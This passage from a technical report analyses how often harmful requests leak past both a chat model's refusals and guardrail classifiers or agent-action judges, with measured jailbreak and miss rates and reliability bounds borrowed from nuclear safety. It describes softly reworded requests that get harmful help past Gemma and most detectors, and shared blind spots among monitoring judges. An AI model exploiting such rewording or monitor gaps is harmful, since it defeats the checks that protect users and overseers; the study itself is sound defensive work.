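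The model under test, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, gave eight responses to each version. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests (52.6%) when they were worded indirectly, 71 (11.0%) when they were worded directly and 12 (1.9%) when they were worded bluntly.

Karne graded the answers against the original requests to test whether indirect requests were simply milder ones that a model is right to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Two automated graders agreed that 297 of these requests received at least one harmful answer. Two people graded a sample of 200 answers and judged nearly all of them harmful. They also confirmed that the three versions of a request asked for the same thing in at least 97% of the sets they checked. But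 they often couldn't tell whether the direct or the blunt version was blunter, so comparisons between those two levels are less reliable.

Four of the detectors are guardrail classifiers that read only the request. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two of these are trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how many indirect requests each detector flagged at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the detector missed and Gemma answered.

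| Detector | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | Leaks among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every detector did worse on the answered requests than on the refused ones, and this also held for direct and blunt wording. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard is small here but larger in direct wording, where it flagged 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. Looser thresholds narrowed the gap but didn't close it. At a false positive rate of 10%, the four guardrails still flagged refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones, on average.

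Severity could also produce this pattern, if Gemma tends to answer the milder requests and the guardrails tend to flag the worse ones. Karne therefore split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Recall, pooled across the four guardrails, was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category. Gemma's answer rate was highest, at 69%, for fraud and other non-violent crime, the category closest to a bank's concerns.

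### The product against the measured leak rate

Karne doesn't compare leak rates with product estimates, but the published figures are enough to calculate both. Gemma answered 71 of the 647 directly worded requests (11.0%), and Qwen3Guard flagged 69% of those 71, which leaves 22 leaks, or 3.4% of the 647. Qwen3Guard missed 11% of all direct requests, so the product estimate is 11.0% × 11%, or 1.2%. The table gives the same calculation for each wording. The results are approximate because the inputs are rounded.

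| Wording | Jailbreak rate | Miss rate | Product | Leak rate | Leak rate ÷ product | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.6% | 60% | 32% | 39% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Direct | 11.0% | 11% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Blunt | 1.9% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.46% | about 20 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the two failure rates gave nearly the right joint rate when both safeguards failed most of the time, but the result was badly wrong when both rarely failed. The figure for blunt wording depends on only 3 leaks among 12 answered requests. The 95% interval for the conditional miss rate is 5% to 57%, so the true ratio could be as low as 4 or well over 40.

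There is also an arithmetical reason to expect this pattern. Dividing the formula with φ by the product gives:

leak rate ÷ product = 1 + φ × √( (1 − j)(1 − m) / (j·m) )

The correlation φ was similar in all three wordings, but the square root grows as j and m shrink. When both rates are small, halving them roughly doubles the relative excess at the same φ. Better components can therefore increase the product's relative error, even though fewer harmful answers get out. The Fréchet limit caps the ratio at 1 divided by the larger of the two rates. The cap is 1.7 for indirect wording, so the product could not have been far off there, but it is 20 for the bank, where the rates are 4% and 5%.

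If φ were between 0.2 and 0.3 at the bank's rates, the leak rate would be between 1.1% and 1.5%. This is only an illustration, since φ changes with the components and the mix of requests.

Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B in place of Gemma, and one result comes close to the bank's two rates. Qwen3-32B answered 27 of the blunt requests (4.2%), and Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of them. Llama Guard's recall in the paper is 1.4 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones, which implies that it missed 8 or 9 of the 27. The leak rate for these undisguised requests was therefore about 1.3%, which is five times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two rates and about a third of the Fréchet limit.

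Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, but the product of their error rates was no worse an estimate of the leak rate than it was with Gemma. The same kind of calculation gives a leak rate of about 47% for indirect wording, against a product of 45%, and about 4% for direct wording, against 1.9%. Part of the reason is that Qwen3-32B answers more requests, which lowers the cap on the ratio of leak rate to product, but φ was also no higher than with Gemma.

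Mixing wordings in a test set adds another source of error. When the three versions are pooled in equal numbers, Gemma's jailbreak rate is 21.8% and Qwen3Guard's miss rate is 24.3%. Their product is 5.3%, but the leak rate is 14.3%. Nearly two thirds of the gap between the product and the leak rate arises because indirect requests are harder for both components. The rest is overlap within each wording, which a supplier's breakdown by wording would not show.

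### Explicit wording as a common cue

To find out why the same requests get past both components, Karne measured a "harm reading" inside Gemma: how far a request's activations lie along the line from typical harmless prompts to typical harmful ones, in standard deviations of harmless traffic. Among indirectly worded requests, those Gemma refused averaged 3.1 and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 from the blunt version to the softest version it answered. A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 for the same requests, although the two scales can't be compared directly.

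These readings show only that wording, refusals and guardrail verdicts change together. Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, a technique called steering. Karne used half of the requests to calculate the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version. From the other half, Karne took the indirect requests that Gemma had answered and added this change to their activations, without changing their text.

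Without steering, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests. It flagged 91% when Karne added half of the average change and 100% with all of it. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Two further tests suggest that the guardrail was responding to bluntness as well as to harm:

- Karne removed the part of the change that lay along the guardrail's own harm direction. Half of the remaining change still raised the flag rate to 57%, and all of it raised the rate to 85%.
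- Karne calculated the change from harmless requests alone, rewritten in the same three ways. Half of this change raised the flag rate to 70%, and all of it to 96%.

Karne describes the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it. The experiment covered one guardrail, and removing one direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations. Still, the result of the harmless-request test is hard to explain if the guardrail judges only a request's purpose.

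### Adding more detectors

In Karne's tests, pairing detectors did not reduce leaks when the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged was held at 1%. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven detectors, blocking a request if either one flagged it. The best single detector leaked 153 of the 344 requests and the best pair leaked 108, but the pair wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. At 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone leaked 116. When Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair leaked 163. All seven together leaked 184.

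Averaging the two detectors' scores worked better for one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which leaked 133. For the other 20 pairs, neither method beat the best single detector.

Fifteen of the pairs missed more of the 344 requests together than independence would predict, but usually only slightly more. Even if its misses had been independent, the best pair under the either-one rule would have leaked 149 requests, compared with 153 for the best single detector, so overlap was only a small part of the problem. Each detector's miss rate is already high on these requests because they are ones that Gemma answers when they are softly worded. Each detector in a pair must also flag fewer requests to stay within a shared false positive budget.

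Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier, but their detectors read the whole exchange, and their test attacks all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harm that is hidden in a request can be visible in the answer, so Karne's results may be too pessimistic for a guardrail that also reads answers.

### Training a guardrail to look past the wording

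Karne next tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and testing it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. The table shows recall on these 105. It also shows false positive rates on ordinary harmless requests in indirect wording and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

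| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on all three wordings of harmful requests almost eliminated the misses, but it also made the guardrail more likely to flag indirect wording, even in harmless requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings corrected most of this. On the 197 test requests in indirect wording, the increase in recall from 24% to 89% lowers the calculated leak rate from about 41% to about 6%. Average recall on 24 other benchmarks also rose, from 44% to 55%.

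The remaining drawback was more false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words. Karne roughly halved these false alarms, to 4.8%, by adding harmless requests that contain such words and penalizing changes to the guardrail's original scores on harmless text, while recall stayed at 88%. A more common remedy, adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, backfired because those prompts are mostly indirect and taught the guardrail that indirect wording is safe. When Karne added them to the training set of harmful requests in original wording, recall on the answered requests fell to 4%.

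The method suits a supplier with many customers because it labels every harmful request as unsafe, whether or not a particular model would answer it, so the supplier doesn't need access to each integrator's model. It also worked on Llama Guard 3, raising recall from 5% to 90%. However, false positives on prompts with alarming words rose to between 13% and 30%, depending on the version. All the requests were single messages in English, and Karne did not test whether attackers could find new wordings that defeat a retrained guardrail.

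### Rules and judges on an agent's actions

Yang tested detectors that check an agent's actions, such as running a command. The test does not involve a model that refuses requests, so it measures how much the detectors' misses overlap. One detector is a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The others are four model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, which read the same action and give a verdict. The test set has 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

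The judges based on Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the 560. They shared 29 of those misses, compared with about 6 expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 75 and shared 7 of those misses with the Opus judge, close to the 8 expected under independence.

These counts treat a referral to a human reviewer as a catch. If referrals count as misses, φ is between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the four pairs of a judge and the rules. Using judges from different vendors made little difference to the overlap. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the GPT and Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

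### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each missed at the stack's typical rate. The typical rate is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

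Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, so the typical rate is also 10.5%, and they missed 5.2% together:

ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) = (−2.96) ÷ (−2.25) = 1.32

The two judges therefore protect about as well as one and a third independent judges. For the rules and Opus, the typical rate is 11.9% and the equivalent number of independent judges is 2.06, slightly above 2 because they missed one fewer action together than independence predicts.

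With referrals counted as misses, each pair of judges was worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and all four judges together were worth 1.65. A judge paired with the rules was worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers. If the bank's model and guardrail were worth 1.32 layers, their combined leak rate would be about 1.7%.

The measure's minimum is exactly 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. At the bank's rates, complete overlap gives 1.04. For very unequal layers, the minimum can be close to 2, so a high number may be weak evidence of independence. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each result.

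A layer's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how many actions it would catch that the other layers missed. Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted how many of the stack's missed actions one more layer would catch, with referrals counted as misses. Across the four stacks, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, although their own miss rates were similar (13.9% for the rules and an average of 13.3% for the judges). Adding a set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but produced no additional catches, because the judges had already caught the actions that the new rules covered. An integrator who chooses a second guardrail by its attested miss rate could therefore pick one that catches few of the actions the first layer misses.

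### Does the rule layer fail independently?

The product was close to the joint miss rate for the rules and judges, but there are several reasons not to treat this as a general result. One reason is that the rules and Opus had only 7 joint misses in 560. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate is 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the product.

The mix of actions also helped. The rules did far worse on Yang's cloud collection, where they missed 52.9% of actions, than on the other two, but the judges did relatively well there. In the pooled results, this offset hid the fact that the rules and judges tended to fail together within individual collections. The odds ratios, adjusted for collection, were between 1.7 and 4.0, although none was statistically significant. An integrator whose traffic resembles only one collection would not benefit from the offset.

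Independence also helps little when one layer misses half the actions it should catch. If a judge misses 10.5% of these actions and the rules independently miss 52.9%, 5.6% still get through.

On a set of risky code snippets from another team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The overlap between a judge's misses and the rules' misses was only about halfway between the level expected under independence and complete overlap. Misses by pairs of judges were closer to complete overlap.

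Yang also tried to establish independence with an equivalence test, which required the whole confidence interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, a range chosen in advance. Finding no significant association would not have been enough, because the sample might have been too small to detect one. None of the four pairs of a judge and the rules passed the equivalence test, and three had too little data to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1.

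All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3. Yang rejected this test as evidence of independence because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, also passed it. At the bank's rates, that odds ratio gives a leak rate of 1.1%, more than five times the product estimate. An odds ratio of 2 gives 0.37%, so a pair that passed the stricter test could still leak at nearly twice the product estimate.

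The cause of the overlap between judges is also uncertain. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, and estimated that difficulty could explain 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint failure, depending on whether the score included the rule layer and how referrals were counted. The rest isn't necessarily due to a shared mechanism, because the score may be a poor measure of difficulty. Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were a weakness the judges shared. If anything, two judges missed these commands together less often than they did other actions, but this rests on at most 3 joint misses for any pair of judges.

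### Where the product came close

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives another joint count, from tests of the company's own safeguards with prompts designed to produce images that break its policies. One safeguard checks the prompt, and another checks the images. OpenAI measured both on the violating images that the model had produced, so their joint miss rate is already conditional on the model producing such an image. In the table, the product row and the leak rate as a share of all images are calculations from OpenAI's counts.

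| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the policy | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check missed | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Image check missed | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Product of the two miss rates | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Both missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Leak rate, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Multiplying the two checks' miss rates gives almost the right answer in thinking mode and one about a quarter too low in standard mode. This works only because OpenAI measured the checks on what the model let through. Thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, produced violating images less than a third as often as standard mode, but the leak rate hardly changed because the checks missed a much larger share of those images. Combining thinking mode's 6.7% rate of violating images with the 3.9% miss rate measured in standard mode would have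 predicted a leak rate of 0.26%, about a third of the actual figure. Better refusals may not explain the whole increase in the miss rate, since the two modes may also produce different kinds of image.

The product of the two failure rates came closest to the measured rate of joint failure when the safeguards examined different evidence, such as text patterns and meaning, or a prompt and an image. It was also fairly close for Gemma and Qwen3Guard on indirect requests, but only because both failed more than half the time. It was much too low for pairs that seldom failed and judged the meaning of the same text. The bank's model and the guardrail that reads its requests are such a pair.

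## Tighter limits from partial knowledge of the overlap

Partial evidence about how the failures overlap can support a figure between the 4% limit, which assumes no benefit from the bank's guardrail, and the product estimate of 0.2%, which assumes a benefit that nobody has established. The table lists five kinds of evidence and the limit each one supports. The fourth row is for a system with three layers that each fail 5% of the time.

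| Evidence | Assumption about how failures overlap | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates for each type of attack | None | 1.4% in a good case, 4% in a bad one |
| A cap on φ | φ is no higher than the cap | 1.5% for a cap of 0.3 |
| An allowance for shared causes | Failures are independent apart from the shared causes | 1.2% for an allowance of 1% |
| Measured overlaps between pairs of layers | None | 1% if each pair fails together 1% of the time |
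| A component that may never fail | Its flaws, if any, are a fixed fact about it | 0.2% if it has a 5% chance of being flawed |

Rates by attack type and measured overlaps give limits that hold however the failures are related, provided the measurements represent the bank's traffic. The other three limits also depend on an assumption about dependence that the integrator has to defend.

### Error rates for each type of attack

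Suppose both suppliers break down their error rates by the same types of attack. The leak rate for each type cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates for that type, so:

leak rate ≤ sum over types of (share of attempts × smaller of the two rates)

In this invented example, the model is better at resisting single messages and the classifier is better at catching long conversations:

| Type of attack | Share of attempts | Jailbreak rate | Miss rate | Most that can leak, as a share of all attempts |
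|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 60% | 1% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Long conversations | 40% | 8.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 5% | 1.4% |

The overall rates are still 4% and 5%, but the limit falls from 4% to 1.4%. A breakdown by attack type lowers the limit only if each component is the stronger one on some type. In the earlier example with blunt and indirect requests, the model has the lower failure rate for both types, so the limit stays at 70% × 1% + 30% × 11% = 4%.

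Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) studied upper limits of this kind for pairs of programs, including ready-made ones, in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*. They found that the limits depend heavily on how each program's failure rate varies between kinds of input and on how detailed the records are. In some cases, an assessor can establish a limit very close to the true failure rate before the system goes into operation.

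Breaking the rates down to single requests can make the upper limit exact. A classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict has a miss rate of either 0% or 100% on each request, so the smaller of the two rates is either zero or the model's compliance rate on that request. The sum of these smaller rates across requests is the leak rate.

But a finer breakdown leaves fewer attempts of each type, which increases the sampling error. Suppose each supplier tested 600 single messages and 400 long conversations. For 95% confidence overall, the integrator needs a 98.75% upper limit on each of the four rates. The limits that matter are about 2.4% for the model on single messages (6 successes in 600) and 4.2% for the classifier on long conversations (8 misses in 400). Together they give a leak rate of at most 3.1%. This is more than double the 1.4% calculated from the observed rates, but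 well below the 5.41% limit from the overall rates.

The shares must also match the bank's traffic. If the integrator doesn't know the shares, it can use the limit for the worst type alone. That limit is 2% here for any mix of single messages and long conversations, and 11% in the example with blunt and indirect requests. Neither figure covers a type of attack that the suppliers didn't test.

### When only one supplier gives a breakdown

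If the model's supplier reports rates by type but the classifier's supplier does not, the limit goes back to 4%, because the classifier's misses could include every attempt the model complied with.

*A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) addresses a similar gap for nuclear reactors. Either of two channels can shut the reactor down, one made only of hardware and one that also contains software. Engineers could estimate the hardware's failure rate for each class of emergency but had only an overall rate for the software.

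Bishop and colleagues propose a method called bin-filling, which assigns the software's failures to the classes of emergency in which the other channel is weakest, until no failures are left. In their worked example, this gives a system failure rate of 7.3 in a million. Spreading the software's failures evenly over all emergencies gives 0.68 in a million, about eleven times lower.

In the worst case for the bank, all the classifier's misses occur in long conversations, where the model complies 8.5% of the time. The classifier misses 5% of all attempts, and long conversations make up 40% of attempts, so it would miss 12.5% of the long conversations. The leak rate would then be 40% × 8.5% × 12.5%, or about 0.43%.

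This is far below 4% because bin-filling assumes the failures are independent within each type of attempt. That holds if at least one component is equally likely to fail on every attempt of a given type. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for simple hardware, whose reliability depends mainly on which equipment an emergency requires. If neither component is that simple, they recommend a more conservative method, such as the one by Popov and colleagues.

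Neither a chat model nor a classifier is that simple. For the blunt and indirect requests, bin-filling gives a limit of 11% × 5%, or 0.55%. In the version where half the indirect requests were much harder than the rest, the leak rate was 0.63%, so the supposed limit was too low.

Bishop and Strigini (2014) use even less information in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. They consider two programs from the same development process whose failures are independent on any given input. If no input has a difficulty above h, the programs fail together at most h times as often as one program fails. The same reasoning applies to the bank. If the model complied with each request at most 20% of the time, the leak rate would be at most 20% × 5%, or 1%.

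They also give an upper limit on the joint failure rate of (k + 1)² ÷ 4k times the product, where k is the ratio of the highest difficulty to the lowest. In about 3,000 programs written for one simple mathematical problem, k was 2.25, so the limit was only 17% above the product.

However, Bishop and Strigini know of no credible way to estimate these difficulties for a particular safety system. The problem is worse for language models because some prompts may succeed every time, which would make h 100%. If the model never complies with some requests, the lowest difficulty is zero and k is infinite. The integrator then has no better limit than the original 4%.

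### A cap on φ

If the integrator can argue that φ, the correlation between the two failures, is no higher than some value, the formula from the first section becomes a limit:

leak rate ≤ j·m + (cap on φ) × √( j(1 − j) · m(1 − m) )

At the bank's rates, this gives:

| Cap on φ | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.8% |
| 0.89 | 4% |

The last row is the highest φ possible with these error rates. Yang gives the formula for this maximum, in which j is the smaller rate:

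highest possible φ = √( j(1 − m) ÷ (m(1 − j)) )

The maximum correlation is 1 only if the two rates are equal, and it falls quickly as they move apart. For a jailbreak rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, the maximum is only 0.20, and at that value the classifier misses everything the model lets through.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a test in which this matters. Grok 4.5 handed tasks to Mistral Small in 1,901 missions, and the two agents failed 1.7% and 5.9% of the time, not far from the bank's rates. The published figures imply that Mistral failed on all 33 missions on which Grok had failed, so the overlap was complete, yet φ was only about 0.53. An engineer who had assumed a cap of 0.6 would have ruled out nothing. (Grok's bad output may have caused some of Mistral's failures, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

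Ranking pairs by φ can also mislead when the error rates within a pair differ. In the same team's main experiment, φ was 0.75 for the pair of agents from one vendor and 0.82 for the pair from different vendors, although the two pairs' odds ratios did not differ significantly. One agent in the same-vendor pair failed much more often than the other, which lowered the highest φ that pair could reach.

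It may therefore be better to cap the odds ratio. For a given odds ratio, the leak rate x is the solution of:

x(1 − j − m + x) = odds ratio × (j − x)(m − x)

At the bank's rates, a φ of 0.3 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 15. If the model's jailbreak rate fell to 1% and the odds ratio stayed the same, φ would fall to 0.17. The odds ratio might also change, but a change in the separate rates doesn't automatically shift it.

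Finding a cap on φ is the harder problem. An integrator that has measured φ on its own two components has already counted the leaks and doesn't need a cap. A cap is therefore useful only if it comes from other pairs, but φ varies widely between pairs, from near zero to 0.60 among Yang's alone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, reported that researchers had found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between two software channels. A cap is best used to show how a conclusion would change under different assumptions, and a value borrowed from other pairs shouldn't support a signed claim.

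### An allowance for shared causes

Another approach is to set aside a share g of attempts on which some shared weakness might defeat both components. The integrator assumes that all of these leak and that the failures on the remaining attempts are independent:

leak rate ≤ g + (1 − g) × j × m

For g = 1%, this gives 1% + 99% × 0.2%, or about 1.2%. Eslamimehr proves this limit in *SAGE* for any number of detectors. Strictly, j and m should be the error rates on the attempts that the shared weakness doesn't affect. The attested rates are a safe substitute if the weakness makes each component worse, because they are then at least as high as the rates on unaffected attempts.

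Extra layers cannot take the limit below g, which is 1% here. A third layer that misses 10% of harmful attempts lowers the limit from 1.2% to 1.02%. If the bank tolerates a leak rate of only 0.5%, it has to reduce the shared weakness. If it tolerates 1.1%, the product of the layers' failure rates must be no more than about 0.1%, half its current value. Eslamimehr uses this result to argue for layers with different vendors, training data and types of input, although the experiments with AI agents suggest that changing vendors may achieve little.

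Safety engineers use a related quantity called the beta factor, which Yang describes as the chance that a common cause also takes out the other channels. In the bank's case, it would be the chance that whatever got an attempt past the model also gets it past the classifier. If the classifier otherwise misses at its usual rate:

leak rate = j × (beta + (1 − beta) × m)

A beta of 10% gives a leak rate of 0.58%. Yang's Haiku and Opus judges each made 59 misses and had 29 in common, which corresponds to a beta of about 43%. That beta would give a leak rate of 1.8% at the bank's rates.

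The main difference is that g is a share of all attempts, while beta is a share of one component's failures. If the model's supplier halves the jailbreak rate to 2%, the estimate with a beta of 10% also halves, to 0.29%, but the limit with g = 1% falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%. The 0.29% estimate is right only if the supplier fixed shared failures at the same rate as other failures. In the earlier example where both suppliers eliminated every failure on blunt requests, the leak rate hardly fell, so a fixed allowance would have described the effect better.

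Neither quantity has an established standard value for language models. Some industries limit how much reliability an engineer may claim from redundancy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call such limits "rules of thumb" that an industry accepts by consensus and that may lack a solid scientific basis. They add that software engineers have much less experience to draw on.

An allowance for shared causes works best for weaknesses that defeat both components almost every time. If 1% of harmful attempts are in a language that neither component handles, g = 1% fits well. The allowance works badly when some attempts are merely harder to catch than others. In the example with blunt and indirect requests, the model and classifier have nothing in common, so an engineer looking for shared causes might set g to zero and get a limit of 0.2%, half the actual leak rate. Counting indirect requests as the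 shared cause would raise g to 30%, too high to be a useful limit.

Even 1% may be too low. The leak rate for Qwen3-32B and Llama Guard 3 in Karne's data was about 1.3%, and those requests weren't even disguised.

### Measured overlaps between three or more layers

An integrator with three layers may know how often pairs of them fail together even if nobody has tested all three on the same attempts. For example, each guardrail supplier might have tested its product with the same chat model, while a third party compared the two guardrails.

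*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the safety guarantees of an AI agent's three layers using the chain rule if each layer's conditional probabilities are known, and a Fréchet-type limit if only the separate probabilities are known. Measured pairwise overlaps are useful when the available information falls between these two cases.

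Suppose each of three layers fails on 5% of harmful attempts, and each pair fails together on 1%. The product of the three rates is 0.0125%, but the separate rates alone allow a leak rate of up to 5%. Linear programming can show how the overlaps change these limits. The unknowns are the shares of attempts that fall into each of the eight possible combinations of success and failure. These shares cannot be negative, must add up to 100%, and must match the measured rates and overlaps. Within those constraints, the method finds the highest and lowest possible share of attempts on which all three layers fail.

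| Per 1,000 harmful attempts | Fewest leaks | Most leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No layer fails | 880 | 870 |
| Exactly one fails | 90 | 120 |
| Exactly two fail | 30 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 10 |

Both columns fit every measurement, so the leak rate is between 0% and 1%. The upper limit is a fifth of what the separate rates allow, but 80 times the product.

The upper limit in this case can be found without a computer. Three layers cannot all fail more often than any two of them do, so a single measured pair would have been enough. Linear programming is more useful when the measurements have margins of error or when the integrator wants a different quantity, such as the rate of false refusals. If each of three layers wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and any two of them both wrongly flag 0.4%, the combined rate of false refusals is between 1.8% and 2.2%. The separate rates alone would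 give a range of 1% to 3%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this method into a certificate that allows for sampling error. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for each measured rate and overlap, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them. They search all joint distributions consistent with these intervals. If the true values lie within the intervals, the search includes the true distribution, so the result is valid however the failures depend on each other.

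Their certificate gives the lowest chance that all the agents succeed. For leaks, the integrator would use the same program to find the highest chance that all the layers fail. If the three-layer figures came from tests of 1,000 attempts each, the limit would rise from 1% to about 2.2%.

Measuring overlaps among larger groups can tighten the limits considerably. In a test of four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, all four succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Using only the separate rates and the pairwise overlaps, the program gave a lower limit of 24.6% for that figure. Adding the four three-way overlaps raised the limit to 41.2%.

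But each new measurement uses part of the permitted error, which widens the other intervals, so adding one can occasionally weaken the certificate. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that fixing the shares of error in advance for the largest set of measurements avoids this. In their example, doing so lowers the certified rate by about one percentage point when only the pairs are used and does not change it when the groups of three are included.

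A direct count would have given a tighter limit than either set of overlaps. The 53.3% alone gives a lower limit of about 50% at 95% confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use the direct count when someone has run the whole system on the same missions, and the program otherwise.

The method assumes that all the measurements describe the same mix of attempts, though it assumes nothing about dependence. If one guardrail's overlap with the model was measured on disguised requests and the other's on blunt ones, the limit may be wrong. Sometimes the program finds no distribution that fits all the measurements, which is a clear warning that the tests don't match. But it may find one even when they don't match, so the integrator still has to compare the test conditions.

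### Fitting a model of the dependence

Some engineers would instead fit a statistical model to the separate rates and pairwise overlaps, and use it to calculate how often all the layers fail together. A common choice in reliability work is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which assumes that a single hidden factor with a bell-shaped distribution, such as difficulty, causes all the correlation. The result looks more precise because it is a single figure instead of a range.

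Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They construct two systems of three components in which every component succeeds 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, but only one follows the Gaussian model. The table shows how the two systems differ. Its second row follows from the published figures.

| | Follows the model | Doesn't follow the model |
|---|---|---|
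| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All three fail | 20.4% | 26.5% |

Data on single components and pairs cannot distinguish the two systems, so an engineer who fits the model gets the figures in the first column for both. If the second system's components were safeguards, the engineer would understate its leak rate by six percentage points.

Collecting more data makes this worse. The fitted model's error stays at about six points, but its confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the chance of the stated limit being correct then tends to zero. They also simulated it, with 200 runs at each sample size and limits that should have been correct 95% of the time:

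| Missions per run | Limit correct, system follows the model | Limit correct, system doesn't follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The limit from linear programming was correct in all 1,600 runs.

They chose the second system because it was the worst one that fits the pairwise data, so the result doesn't show that real safeguards behave like this. But it means that a good fit to pairwise data is no evidence that the model is right about three or more layers. A fitted model can still give a useful estimate, as long as the integrator doesn't present its confidence interval as a guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise report the fitted figure as a diagnostic and never certify it.

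### A component that may never fail

In one special case, multiplying probabilities is justified without measuring the overlap. The case comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and assessors accepted that it would sometimes fail. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may contain no design faults.

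Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a component "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail however long it operates. They prove that:

chance that both fail ≤ (failure rate of the ordinary component) × (chance that the other is imperfect)

The proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if the ordinary component fails and the other one is imperfect.
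2. Assume the worst about an imperfect component, namely that it fails every time the ordinary one does.
3. Whether a component is imperfect is a fixed fact about it and doesn't change from one input to the next. A failure of the ordinary component on a particular input therefore doesn't make imperfection more likely, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The last step doesn't work for two components that both have ordinary failure rates, because some inputs are harder than others for both.

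To apply this argument, the bank could restrict its assistant to 300 approved answers. The model would choose an answer, and a short program would send it only if the text exactly matched one on the list. The check is perfect if the program has no bugs, everything sent to the user passes through it, and none of the approved answers can do harm. If the bank puts the chance of any flaw at 5%, and the model still produces something harmful on 4% of harmful attempts, the leak rate is at most 4% × 5%, or 0.2%.

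This figure matches the product estimate but means something different. The 5% is now a degree of belief about one program, not a share of attempts. If the check is perfect, nothing leaks, and if it isn't, as many as 4% of attempts could leak. The 0.2% is an average over these two possibilities, so the bank shouldn't expect to see a 0.2% leak rate in its logs.

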